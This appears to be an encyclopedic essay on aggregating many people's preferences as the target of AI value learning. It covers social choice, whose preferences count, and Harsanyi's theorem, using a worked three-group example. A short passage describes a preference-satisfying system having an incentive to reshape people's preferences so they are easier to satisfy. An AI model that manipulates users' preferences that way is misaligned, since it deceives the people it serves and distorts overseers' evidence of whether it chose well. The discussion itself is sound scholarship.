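# Aggregating many people's preferences as the target of AI value learning, and whether the preferences must be jointly satisfiable

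## What it means to give an AI system many people's preferences as its target

Preference aggregation combines several people's preferences into one ranking, score or decision. Social choice theory, a field within economics and political theory, studies it mostly in relation to voting and public policy. In research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, one proposal is that a system should aim at the combined preferences of everyone it affects. This proposal has supporters in moral philosophy and computer science, and a common way of training chatbots already implements a version of it, whether or not the developers think of it in those terms.

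### Learning an aim from evidence about people

For most of the history of AI, designers wrote down an objective and built a machine to pursue it. This works for chess, but it works badly wherever people cannot write down completely and correctly what they want. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) describes a program that learned to play the racing game CoastRunners by maximising its score. It scored highly by going in circles and never finished the race. Such a machine does what its program specifies, and Soares warns in *The Value Learning Problem* that the specification may match human intentions poorly.

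Value learning tries to avoid this difficulty by building an AI system that infers its aim from evidence about people, so that nobody has to write the aim by hand. LessWrong's *Value learning*, an entry on a web forum about rationality and AI, credits the suggestion to a 2011 paper by Daniel Dewey. Dewey proposed giving the system a pool of possible scoring formulas, each with a probability, instead of the single formula used in earlier designs. Many kinds of evidence can shift those probabilities. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *If We Succeed* (2022), counts people's choices, inaction, commands and requests, as well as the artefacts and social structures they have made.

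Slides for a talk by Russell (Future of Life Institute, 2019) describe a toy problem in which a robot infers the preferences of just one person. The person values paperclips at 49 cents each and staples at 51. The robot knows the two values add up to a dollar, but at first it treats every split as equally likely. The person moves first and makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. Then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

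Making two staples is worth slightly more at first, $1.02 against $1.00 for one of each item. But the robot would infer from two staples that the person strongly prefers staples and make 90 more, for a total of $46.92. If the person makes one of each, the robot infers that the person has little preference between them and makes 50 of each, for a total of $51.00. So the person does better by giving up two cents at first to show the robot their preferences.

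In this problem the robot has a fact to find, the figure of 49 cents. Suppose a second person values paperclips at 90 cents and staples at 10. To that person, 90 paperclips are worth $81 and the mixture only $50, while the first person still does best with the mixture. The robot could learn both people's values perfectly and still be unable to determine what to make. More observation will not help, because the robot also needs a decision about how much each person's wishes should count.

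Most AI systems that matter affect more than one person, and *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) starts from the point that some disagreement about how a system should behave is inevitable once its actions affect several people. Researchers were slow to take up this problem. CHAI (2020), a research centre where Russell works, acknowledged that its basic model of one human and one robot treats the human race as if it were a single agent. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, likewise found that discussion had centred on "one-to-one" cases, which they attributed partly to how hard even those are.

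A developer who wants a system to learn many people's preferences has to decide whose preferences to include, and a developer who never considers the question will decide it by accident. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a developer who pools the judgments of an unrepresentative group of contractors. The resulting system's target combines those contractors' judgments in some way, and there is no basis for calling it society's preference.

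### The proposal

The proposal is to learn each stakeholder's preferences and combine them into a target, which is the ranking or score over outcomes or behaviours that the system should learn and act on. A stakeholder is a person or group whose preferences count in making the target.

One source of the idea is preference utilitarianism, a moral theory that R. M. Hare set out in 1981 and Peter Singer defended for much of his career. It judges actions by how far they fulfil the preferences of everyone affected, whereas classical utilitarianism judges them by the pleasure and pain they produce. Hare's version assumed some way of resolving conflicts between people's preferences, for instance by giving them numerical weights, and critics challenged that assumption. Anyone who builds the theory into a machine also needs a way to resolve these conflicts.

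In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell restates three principles from his book *Human Compatible* (2019). A machine's only objective should be to maximise the realisation of human preferences. It should start out uncertain about what those preferences are. Human behaviour should be its ultimate source of information about them. The principles don't specify how to combine different people's preferences, which Russell lists among the open problems. Some people have evil preferences, some want things chiefly to have more than their neighbours, and it is unclear how to compare the strength of different people's preferences.

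Aggregation also arises in practice through training from human feedback, in which people compare a model's outputs and developers tune the model towards the ones people prefer. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that when people disagree, fitting a single score to their judgments no longer just estimates something they share, but also settles their disagreement.

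Some critics of the proposal have stated it more exactly than its supporters. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) formulate it as the thesis that a system serving several people should act to maximise the satisfaction of their aggregate preferences. They reject this thesis and want AI systems to follow standards that suit their social roles, such as the role of a general-purpose assistant, with stakeholders negotiating those standards. Gabriel thinks that what he calls "aggregationist" approaches face formidable obstacles, partly because preferences are an unreliable guide to what people really want and partly because maximising satisfaction may distribute it very unfairly. A different line of work, called coherent extrapolated volition, looks beyond people's present preferences to those they would have if they knew more and had thought longer.

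These objections apply to different parts of the proposal. Gabriel's objection that preferences are unreliable concerns the inputs, while his objection about distribution concerns how the proposal combines them. A case small enough to work out by hand helps keep such objections separate.

### One assistant, three groups

Suppose that a company runs a single AI assistant for a whole population and has to settle how it treats political questions. The same policy will apply to every user. The company is considering three policies:

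- A: the assistant gives its own opinion.
- B: the assistant refuses to answer.
- C: the assistant sets out the main positions.

The population falls into three groups, and everyone within a group feels the same way. The numbers are invented.

| Group | Share of people | A: own opinion | B: refusal | C: main positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 45% | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Group 2 | 35% | 0 | 6 | 3 |
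| Group 3 | 20% | 0 | 4 | 5 |

Real populations do not divide so neatly, though researchers do look for such groups. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025), for example, describes a method that uses people's observed choices to cluster them by how similar their value preferences are.

The table is a preference profile, a list of all stakeholders' preferences over the same options. Each entry is a utility, a number showing how strongly a stakeholder favours an option. If we keep only the order, Group 1 ranks the options A, C, B; Group 2 ranks them B, C, A; and Group 3 ranks them C, B, A.

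Beyond the order of the options, the numbers are usually taken to describe preferences over lotteries, which are random choices among options with fixed probabilities. For instance, the assistant might give its opinion (A) with probability 0.2 and refuse (B) with probability 0.8. Group 1's average utility for this lottery is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2, the same as its utility for C, so it would be as happy with C as with the lottery. Group 2 puts C halfway between A and B, so it would be as happy with C as with a fair coin toss between A and B.

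This reading rests on a 1944 result by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who showed that an agent whose preferences meet certain conditions can be treated as choosing whatever has the highest average utility. One condition is transitivity: if you prefer X to Y and Y to Z, you must prefer X to Z. Russell has the same construction in mind when he describes human objectives as "preferences among lotteries over complete futures". The construction defines what the numbers mean within each group, but it doesn't establish whether Group 1's 10 stands for a stronger feeling than Group 2's 6. Any method that adds numbers across groups needs another basis for that comparison.

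The company can choose only from the feasible set, which contains the options it can bring about given its resources and the laws of nature. In the example, these options are A, B, C and the lotteries among them. A policy under which the assistant both gives its opinion and refuses to answer is impossible, so it is not in the feasible set, even though many people would like it.

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) allows for cases in which a system's task rules out even a single stakeholder's favourite response, before anyone else's preferences are considered. Its example is a chatbot that helps secondary-school students find a university programme. The education authorities want it to cover public and private institutions, parents' associations want its answers to include scholarships and admission requirements, and eight educational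 institutions each want prominence for their own agenda. When a student who likes playing and thinking about video games asks what to study, the chatbot names the top three computer science degrees in the country, which leaves at least five of the eight institutions unmentioned.

### Rules, and what they have to do

To get from the profile to a policy the company needs an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns a preference profile into one ranking, score or choice. Bachmann and colleagues write the whole AI system as a function of this sort:

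f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) = Y

Here X is what the user typed, P₁ to Pₙ are the stated preferences of the n stakeholders, and Y is the system's output. For a fixed X, f picks an outcome from the stakeholders' preferences, just as a voting rule picks a candidate from ballots.

The definition is broad enough that "always do what Group 3 likes best" counts as an aggregation rule, and this rule selects C. Social choice theorists call such a rule dictatorial. Bachmann and colleagues believe many present AI systems do not meet even that standard, because they either give stakeholders no way to state their preferences or ignore those preferences.

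So a rule needs some further merit, and Pareto efficiency is the least controversial candidate. An option is Pareto efficient if no other feasible option is better for someone and worse for no one. Suppose the company also considers a policy D, under which the assistant sets out the main positions but carelessly misstates one. Groups 1, 2 and 3 rate D at 1, 2 and 3, and they rate C at 2, 3 and 5. Everyone does better under C, so a sensible rule will never select D.

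Pareto efficiency cannot be used to choose among the original three policies, however. Group 1 likes A best, Group 2 likes B best, and Group 3 likes C best. Switching from any policy to another makes the group that likes it best worse off, so all three are Pareto efficient. Pareto efficiency also has little to do with fairness. Bachmann and colleagues note that an outcome can be Pareto efficient even if it is ideal for one stakeholder and terrible for all the others. Policy A comes close to this, since it has a value of 10 for 45% of the people and 0 for the other 55%.

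No policy is the favourite of more than half the people. A is the most common first choice and also the most common last choice. Nobody ranks C last, but only one person in five ranks it first. An argument for B would need a different basis, perhaps how well B does against A alone. The company cannot determine from the profile alone which of these facts should decide its choice.

### Two questions

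The example leaves out most of the work of turning such a profile into a common target. It assumes that the company has already decided to count the users (and not, say, the politicians whom the answers discuss), that it knows their utilities, and that the three groups' utilities are measured on one scale. In practice, developers have to decide whom to count and how to compare their utilities, choose a rule for combining them, and then learn the result from incomplete data about what people say and do.

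The other question is whether the finished target would be coherent, that is, whether it would give consistent guidance over the options the system may face. What coherence requires is disputed. On one view, the preferences behind the target must be jointly realizable, which means that at least one feasible option satisfies them all.

The three groups fail if each is satisfied only by its favourite policy, since their favourites differ. They pass if each is satisfied by any policy it rates above zero, because they rate C at 2, 3 and 5. If the company uses the stricter standard, either the assistant has nothing coherent to aim at, or it has a good aim that will leave some people without the policy they like best.

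## Deciding whose preferences count, and which of their preferences

The three-group example started from a finished table. To fill in a real one, the company would first have to decide whom to ask and what to ask them, and those decisions can determine the outcome before anyone chooses an aggregation rule.

### Three decisions before the formula

In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2020) says that a developer who wants a system to follow society's views must decide whose views to include (standing), how to find out what those views are (measurement), and how to combine them into the single view that guides the system (aggregation). Baum writes about ethical views in general, but anyone who builds an AI system's target from preferences has to make the same decisions.

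Some developers want AI systems to follow society's views because it seems unfair for a few programmers to impose their own ethics on everyone else. Others would rather not deal with ethics and hope society will do it for them. Baum thinks that developers cannot avoid ethics this way and that the fairness argument holds only in a weaker form, because society has no single aggregate view for a system to discover. It has many, depending on whose views the developer counts and how the developer measures and combines them, and some could lead to catastrophic behaviour.

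Even if the system asked people whose preferences to include, someone would first have to choose whom it asks. Baum compares this to women's suffrage, because women in the United States and elsewhere first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them.

Bachmann and colleagues want the public to decide how much weight each group of stakeholders gets, for instance through a deliberative council with expert advisers. This would at least stop a company from overriding everyone else on technical grounds. But somebody has to choose the council's members, and Baum's argument applies to that choice too.

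Baum and Slavkovik (2025) reach the same conclusion in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*. (This is Kevin Baum, not Seth Baum, who wrote the 2020 paper and whom they cite.) They distinguish moral aggregation, which weighs the considerations for and against an option, from social aggregation, which combines the judgments of different people. In their example, a content moderation system must decide whether to remove a post containing the "Napalm Girl" photograph, which shows a naked child and documents the horrors of war. Removing the post protects the child's dignity but suppresses a historical record, and the picture's place in the public domain is a further reason to leave it up.

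That makes one favourable consideration for removal and two for leaving the post up. If an option needs two favourable considerations to be permissible, only leaving the post up passes. If a single unfavourable consideration vetoes an option, neither passes. A developer who doesn't know which standard is right may be tempted to poll users instead. Polling spares the developer from weighing dignity against history, but it requires deciding whose answers count, how to phrase the question and how to combine the replies. In Baum and Slavkovik's words, social aggregation "merely relocates" moral aggregation, often in a way that outsiders cannot see. They don't object to polling, but they want developers to state and defend the assumptions behind it.

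### Who counts, and for how much

Who has standing can affect how a self-driving car drives. Fast driving suits the people in the car, while slower driving saves energy and does less harm to the environment. Baum cites a study in which energy efficiency per mile varied by 13% depending on how the car was programmed. A car that learns how to drive from its occupants gives standing only to them, although everyone lives with the pollution.

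Elections usually exclude children because they are thought to lack the capacity to judge. However, about a quarter of all people are under 15, and their views can differ systematically from those of adults. Parents will look after some of their children's interests, but future generations have no such protection, since people tend to value the future less than the present. There may also be vastly more future people than present ones. A developer who decides to count their preferences can't survey them, so someone alive today has to guess what they would want.

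Baum raises similar problems for animals and for AI systems. A robot that manages livestock and learns its values only from farmers may continue any existing mistreatment. If AI systems had standing and each had one vote, anyone could copy one enough times for the copies to outvote everybody else. Denying them standing for that reason alone might be unjust, as it would be to disenfranchise any other majority.

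So it matters how much each stakeholder counts, as well as who is on the list. In the running example, suppose that the company simply adds up the utilities, and that the groups' numbers are on a common scale, which the next section examines. If each group counts once, the totals are:

- A: 10 + 0 + 0 = 10
- B: 0 + 6 + 4 = 10
- C: 2 + 3 + 5 = 10

The three policies tie. If each person counts once, the company multiplies each group's utility by its share of the population:

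- A: 0.45 × 10 + 0.35 × 0 + 0.20 × 0 = 4.50
- B: 0.45 × 0 + 0.35 × 6 + 0.20 × 4 = 2.90
- C: 0.45 × 2 + 0.35 × 3 + 0.20 × 5 = 2.95

Now A wins easily, and nobody has changed their mind about anything.

Counting each group once might protect small groups, since one person, one vote can let a majority ignore everyone else's preferences. The United States gives every state two senators whatever its population, partly for this reason. But the result then depends on where somebody draws the boundaries between groups. If the company splits Group 1 into a northern and a southern group with identical preferences, A's total rises to 20, while B stays at 10 and C reaches 12. Baum makes the same point about gerrymandering, in which politicians draw electoral districts to suit their own party.

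Many systems that learn from users follow neither method, because they adjust each time somebody interacts with them. Baum's example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from the Twitter users who talked to it. A vocal minority taught it to be obscene, which many people did not want. Suppose members of Group 3 give feedback three times as often as everyone else, and the system counts every piece of feedback equally. For every 100 people, the system then receives 45 pieces of feedback from Group 1, 35 from Group 2 and 60 from Group 3. The averages are about 3.2 for A and B and 3.5 for C, so the smallest group gets its favourite policy by being the most active.

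### What people say, what they do and what they would want

After choosing the people, the company has to choose which of their preferences to use. It could use stated preferences, which people report when asked; revealed preferences, which an observer infers from their choices; or informed preferences, which people would have if they knew the relevant facts and had thought them through.

The preferences a person shows in her behavior can differ from the ones she states. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that observes her driving will learn to go fast, while a car that asks her how she thinks she should drive will learn to save energy. Recording her driving and giving her a questionnaire are both technically simple, and one could argue that either captures what she really wants.

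Estimates of people's preferences can vary widely. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount future gains and losses relative to present ones. The annual rates ranged from −6%, at which the future counts for more than the present, to infinity, at which the future counts for nothing. Some of this variation arises because people treat money and health differently, but much of it seems to come from how the studies measured discounting.

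Asking people what they prefer can reveal their views on options nobody has yet offered them, including rules for how a system should treat other people, but their answers depend on the question. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, cite Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's classic finding that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even though the probabilities are the same. People's preferences also depend on whether an experimenter asks them to choose between options, rate them or price them. Kanwal and Tran conclude that asking about a preference partly creates it.

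Choices are harder to dismiss than statements, because the chooser has to live with the result. But a choice shows only what someone did with the options available. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, notes that circumstances may constrain people's actions, or that people may be giving up one value for another. They may also give in to an urge they had planned to resist. To correct for such mistakes, an AI system needs a theory of how people err, which it may not be able to learn from behaviour alone. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result showing that even a bias towards simple explanations cannot rule out the absurd hypothesis that people are trying to satisfy their preferences as little as possible.

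Using informed preferences avoids the most obvious errors. If someone wants a medicine only because they don't know it will make them ill, a helpful system should not treat that wish as final. But nobody can observe informed preferences, so a developer has to decide how much information and reflection to imagine people having, and whether they reflect alone or together. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who proposed coherent extrapolated volition, hoped that the company of others would make people nicer. Baum replies that groups are also prone to groupthink and favouritism towards their own members.

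Baum also doubts that more reflection always improves people's views. His example is the philosopher David Benatar, who reasoned carefully to the view that having children is wrong, which implies that humanity should die out. Baum thinks this view is worse than the common-sense one Benatar presumably started with. A defender of informed preferences could answer that if the reasoning is sound, we should accept its conclusion. Either way, judging the result requires a standard beyond the fact that someone reached it by reflection.

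Finally, people can answer the same question as consumers or as citizens. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking users whether they would personally enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Their answers are good evidence of what they would enjoy, but not of whether a company should offer such a model, all things considered. In the running example, Group 1's 10 for policy A might mean that its members would enjoy hearing the assistant's opinions, or that they think an assistant should share its opinions. The company should know which it means before combining that number with other groups' numbers.

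### Preferences that a developer might want to leave out

**Wishes to harm others.** A rule that counts every preference gives some weight to a sadist's wish that others suffer. The bluntest remedy is to exclude the sadist, much as some democracies bar convicted felons from voting. Baum objects that somebody has to define who is antisocial, and that ideas about madness and mental illness have changed so much over time that today's may well be wrong. A developer could instead exclude only the malicious preference, which is less harsh but still requires recognising malice. One member of Group 2 may want the assistant to refuse political questions to keep opponents ignorant, while another may fear that a company could sway elections. Both rank the policies B, C, A, so the developer can't tell from the rankings which preference to remove.

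Leaving such preferences in and relying on decent people to outnumber the malicious ones fails where the problem is common. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a case in which most of the people rating text for harmfulness are insensitive to certain kinds of discrimination, such as antisemitic tropes. If each rating counts equally, a system trained on the ratings will almost certainly cause harm. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest relying more on the people whom the harm would affect most, who also tend to know more about it. A developer who does this still has to decide who those people are, which is again a question of standing.

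**Preferences about other people's lives.** The assistant's policy applies to everyone, so the table may include preferences about what other people get to read. Suppose 4 of the 6 points Group 2 gives to refusal (B) come from people who never ask political questions but don't want others to hear a machine's opinions. If the company counts only what people want for themselves, Group 2's score for B falls to 2. With each group counting once, B's total then falls from 10 to 6, and B is no longer part of the three-way tie.

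But the filter removes too much. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention a parent's concern for a child and a feminist's desire to uphold a norm of equality. These preferences are about other people, but they are among those that matter most to the people who hold them. If the company ignores them, it gets a distorted picture of what people value.

Another approach is to give each person the final say over some matters. Baum and Slavkovik take this idea from the economist Amartya Sen, who called it liberalism. If someone thinks nudity is wrong and wants their phone to block it, letting all users vote on what is acceptable would violate that person's autonomy. Individual control works best when the effects stay on one person's phone. The company in the example has ruled out such control by adopting one policy for everybody. Sen also showed that protecting individual control is not always compatible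 with other properties we want from an aggregation rule.

**Preferences adapted to deprivation.** Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum pointed out that people adjust their wants to what is available. Someone who has never been able to see a doctor may not rate medical advice highly. Kanwal and Tran cite feminist and critical race scholarship that finds unequal power similarly shapes preferences about work, care and obedience. An AI system that takes these preferences at face value will give the least to people whose circumstances have lowered their expectations the most.

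The natural filter is to use informed preferences. This helps when a person doesn't know what medical advice can do, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that it works in harder cases. A person who has adapted to an oppressive environment may not be mistaken about any facts, so more information may not change what they want. The developer could instead discount preferences formed under oppression, but would then need an account of oppression and would be overruling the people the filter is meant to help. The objection about overruling people is weaker if the developer lets them try the alternatives and then asks them again.

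**Preferences that the AI system itself changes.** Kanwal and Tran argue that AI systems help shape what people want. Their example is YouTube recommendations that turn a casual listener into an obsessed fan over a weekend. They also cite a network experiment in which simple automated agents encouraged cooperation between selected pairs of participants, and cooperation rose across the whole network.

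Suppose the company adopts policy A, and after a year half of Group 2 has come to share Group 1's preferences. Group 1 now makes up 62.5% of the population, and A's average rises from 4.5 to 6.25. The company could cite the new figures as proof that it chose well, although its choice produced them. A system that aims to satisfy people's current preferences may have an incentive to change those preferences so that they are easier to satisfy.

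The company could keep using people's original preferences, but then it would also ignore everything they had learned since. It could average each person's past, present and future preferences, but would have to decide how much weight to give each period. Kanwal and Tran would rather regulate how preferences change, so that people's values develop without manipulation and in ways they endorse on reflection. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that only some changes are legitimate, but warn that it is hard to tell which ones are.

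People outside the company may also try to change the inputs. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum considers attempts to change who makes up society, through fertility policy or even genocide. Some attempts to influence society's values are good, and he thinks ethics is needed to distinguish them from the bad ones.

### Are preferences a good record of values?

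Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have a more general objection, which would apply even if every preference in the table were decent and well informed. In their account, a person making a decision evaluates the options by several standards, such as honesty or helpfulness, then weighs those standards against one another where possible, and then acts. A developer who records only the resulting preference loses the standards and how the person weighed them.

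One thing the table omits is people's reasons for their preferences. Imagine two members of Group 3 who both prefer that the assistant set out the main positions. One wants to hear every side before making up her mind. The other distrusts the company and doesn't want its machine to offer opinions at all. If the company then considers letting the assistant add its own view when the user asks, the first person may welcome the change and the second hate it, even though their rows in the table are identical.

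The table also requires each person to be able to compare all the options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone choosing between a democratic country, where they risk severe poverty, and a country that offers material security but no political freedom. That person may prefer neither country without regarding them as equally good. If they were equally good, a slightly higher income in one country should settle the choice, but often it wouldn't. A single number for each option cannot represent this, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Li cites a study that gives this worry some experimental support. About half the participants made choices that didn't fit standard models of rational preference.

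Lastly, the theory behind the numbers requires a person's preferences to be consistent with one another, for instance by being transitive. A sadist's preferences can meet this requirement, so the theory doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable.

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 research papers on aligning AI with human values, using a scheme drawn from philosophy, anthropology and sociology to identify the theory of values each paper implied. Most of the papers did not define values and relied heavily on preferences as a stand-in. The reviewers warn that this can reduce complex, culturally rooted ideas to choices between two options. They also worry that people will have fewer ways to contest a system's values as developers replace human raters with synthetic data and with models that judge other models. The review built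 on Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' critique of this practice, so it is not an independent test of that critique. It is evidence that many researchers leave the link between preferences and values unexplained, but not that the resulting systems behave badly.

A defender of preferences can reply that the company just needs to ask about more options. The two members of Group 3 look identical only because the table leaves out the new policy. If a difference in reasons matters to what the assistant should do, it will show up as a difference in preferences over some pair of options, and otherwise the assistant can ignore it. This answer is good in principle, but in practice nobody can ask about every option in advance, and knowing people's reasons lets a system predict their preferences about the rest. So the defender should want the system to learn reasons too, in order to get the preferences right.

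The defender can also stop giving each option a single number. A system could store a range for each option, or a separate score for each value, and leave some pairs of options unranked. This target would sometimes offer no guidance, but that may be appropriate when people cannot compare the options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that single numbers are reasonable for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade one value against another.

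The objection about unacceptable preferences is harder to answer, but it also applies to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' alternative, in which stakeholders negotiate standards for each role. Those stakeholders may hold unacceptable views too, and somebody has to decide who takes part and how to settle their disagreements. A defender of preferences can fairly say that both approaches need moral judgments from outside the data. But leaving out the sadist's wishes means taking a moral position, so a defender who does this cannot claim to be counting everyone's preferences neutrally.

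## Adding up utilities: Harsanyi's theorem and the need for a common scale

Once the company has decided whose preferences to count, it still needs a reason to add the groups' utilities rather than multiply them or look only at the group that does worst. The best-known argument for adding comes from the economist Harsanyi (1955), who showed in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* that anyone who accepts a few modest conditions must use a weighted sum. But the conditions don't determine the weights, and in the running example the choice of policy depends on the weights.

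### The theorem

Harsanyi's aggregation theorem has three premises:

1. Each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. The aggregate ranking satisfies the same axioms.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, the aggregate ranking puts them level too. Economists call this condition Pareto indifference.

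It follows that the aggregate utility of any option x is

U(x) = w₁u₁(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x) + c

Here u₁ to uₙ are the utilities of the n people, w₁ to wₙ are fixed weights, and c is a constant that never affects a comparison. Some weights could be negative, which would mean counting a person's satisfaction as a bad thing. In *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) use a stronger condition to ensure that every weight is positive. Under this condition, one lottery is better overall than another if it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone.

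In their proof, Ann and Bob each receive a piece of fruit. Both like bananas best and coconuts least, so for each of them a banana has utility 1 and a coconut 0. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Ann's utility for an apple is 0.6 and Bob's for a strawberry is 0.5. Ann would then be as happy with an apple as with a 60% chance of a banana and a 40% chance of a coconut. On the aggregate scale, giving them both bananas counts as 1 and giving them both coconuts counts as 0. How good is it to give Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry?

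Imagine tossing a fair coin under one of two arrangements:

- **Together:** heads gives Ann the apple and Bob the strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts.
- **Apart:** heads gives Ann the apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob the strawberry.

Ann has an even chance of an apple under both arrangements, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry. Ann and Bob are each indifferent between the arrangements, so the aggregate ranking must be too. Since two coconuts count as 0, the value of Ann getting an apple and Bob a strawberry must equal the value of Ann getting an apple and Bob a coconut plus the value of Ann getting a coconut and Bob a strawberry. The aggregate value is therefore a sum of one term for Ann and one for Bob.

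The same reasoning determines the value of each part. If Bob gets a coconut whatever happens, only Ann's preferences matter, so giving her an apple must be worth 0.6 times as much as giving her a banana. Let w be the value of giving Ann a banana and Bob a coconut, and v the value of giving Ann a coconut and Bob a banana. The apple and strawberry together are then worth 0.6w + 0.5v, a weighted sum of Ann's and Bob's utilities.

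Someone who cares about equality might object to the coin toss. Ann and Bob do equally badly if the coin lands tails in the first arrangement, while the second always leaves exactly one of them with a coconut. Under Harsanyi's premises, the aggregate ranking can depend on this difference only if Ann or Bob cares about it.

The proof also assumes that any fruit for Ann can go with any fruit for Bob. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that Harsanyi relied on this assumption for decades before stating it. The company's policies don't satisfy it, because the company cannot give Group 1 its 10 points without giving the other groups 0. But the theorem holds without the assumption. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), which also mentions a mistake in Harsanyi's original proof, proves this using a table of everyone's utilities for every option, like the table of the three groups. If the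 aggregate utilities were not a weighted sum of people's utilities, there would be two lotteries that everybody rates equally but the aggregate ranking does not. With this more general proof, more than one set of weights may fit.

### What the theorem rules out, and what it leaves open

Suppose the company scores each policy by the lowest utility that any group gets from it, and scores a lottery by the average score of the policies in it. A and B both score 0. Policy D, the careless version of C that the groups rate at 1, 2 and 3, scores 1. The company would therefore choose D over a lottery that gives A with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.8. But all three groups prefer the lottery, which is worth 2, 4.8 and 3.2 to them.

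*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a post about AI systems that would serve all of humanity, makes this point to people who object to adding utilities. If such a system satisfies the expected-utility axioms but uses any other rule, it may make a choice that is bad for every member of the population. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that a developer can't get far from adding by violating the Pareto condition slightly, because small violations still produce something close to a weighted sum.

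None of this settles which policy the company should choose, because it can get any ranking of the three by choosing suitable positive weights. When each group had the same weight, A, B and C tied at 10. If Group 1's weight rises by a tenth, the totals become 11, 10 and 10.2, and A wins. If Group 2's weight rises by a tenth instead, B wins with 10.6, and if Group 3's does, C wins with 10.5.

Giving everyone equal weight has no definite meaning until someone fixes the units of each person's utilities. People's choices among lotteries determine their utilities only up to a choice of zero and unit, as with temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Utilities of 10, 0 and 2, for example, describe the same preferences as 1, 0 and 0.2. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) points out that the theorem cannot guarantee equal weights unless the scale of the utilities has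 a meaning of its own.

The company could, for instance, rescale each group's utilities so that its worst policy gets 0 and its best gets 1. Group 1's utilities for A, B and C become 1, 0 and 0.2. Group 2's become 0, 1 and 0.5, and Group 3's become 0, 0.8 and 1. Weighting by population gives:

- A: 0.45 × 1 + 0.35 × 0 + 0.20 × 0 = 0.45
- B: 0.45 × 0 + 0.35 × 1 + 0.20 × 0.8 = 0.51
- C: 0.45 × 0.2 + 0.35 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.465

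B now wins, whereas A won easily with the original numbers. Amartya Sen suggested another scale to show that the 0-to-1 scale has no special claim to fairness. It also gives each person's worst option 0, but makes the utilities of all the options add up to 1. Statisticians might prefer to equalise the variance, a measure of how widely a person's utilities spread around their average. The results, again weighted by population and with each group's worst policy at 0, are:

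| Scale | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 4.50 | 2.90 | 2.95 | A |
| Worst 0, best 1 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.465 | B |
| Worst 0, sum 1 | 0.375 | 0.322 | 0.303 | A |
| Equal variance | 1.04 | 1.23 | 1.10 | B |

### What could justify a scale

Many economists have doubted that any scale could be the right one. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) quotes Kenneth Arrow's 1951 claim that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning." Harsanyi answered with an analogy to betting, where a rational person must act as if they assigned probabilities to uncertain events, even with too little information to do so objectively. Similarly, he thought, anyone who makes rational and impartial choices for society must act as if they compared people's utilities. If he is right, the company can't avoid comparing the groups. But the argument doesn't help it compare them correctly, since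 every set of weights is an "as if" comparison.

One could try to make the comparison by direct measurement. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng defends using the smallest increase in happiness that a person can perceive as the unit, an idea that goes back to the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth. The original table would be correct if a member of Group 1 gained ten such units in moving from B to A, and a member of Group 2 gained six in moving from A to B. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that on this method a more sensitive person gains more from the same improvement in income, though that may simply be true. A bigger problem for value learning is that the unit measures happiness, while the table records preferences, which may concern things the person will never experience.

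Another approach is to give everyone equal influence rather than look for the true strengths of their preferences. William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord develop this idea in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. They focus mainly on a person who is unsure which moral theory is right, but the same mathematics applies to a society whose members disagree. They suggest that even if we could measure how strong everyone's preferences are, we might want to give less weight to those of someone who feels so strongly about everything that they would always get their way.

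To define influence, they start from a person who is indifferent between all the options and so has no effect on the total. The further someone's utilities are from that flat pattern, the more influence that person has. If we measure distance in the ordinary geometric way, equal influence means equal variance. One of the other possible measures leads back to the 0-to-1 scale.

MacAskill and his co-authors reject the 0-to-1 scale because it depends only on each person's best and worst options. A person who divides all options into acceptable and unacceptable scores them 1 and 0, and so has a full point at stake whenever a choice crosses that line. Someone whose best and worst options are remote possibilities, such as utopia and global catastrophe, has only a small fraction of a point at stake in any ordinary choice. When the scores are added up, the first person will usually win, even against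 many people of the second kind.

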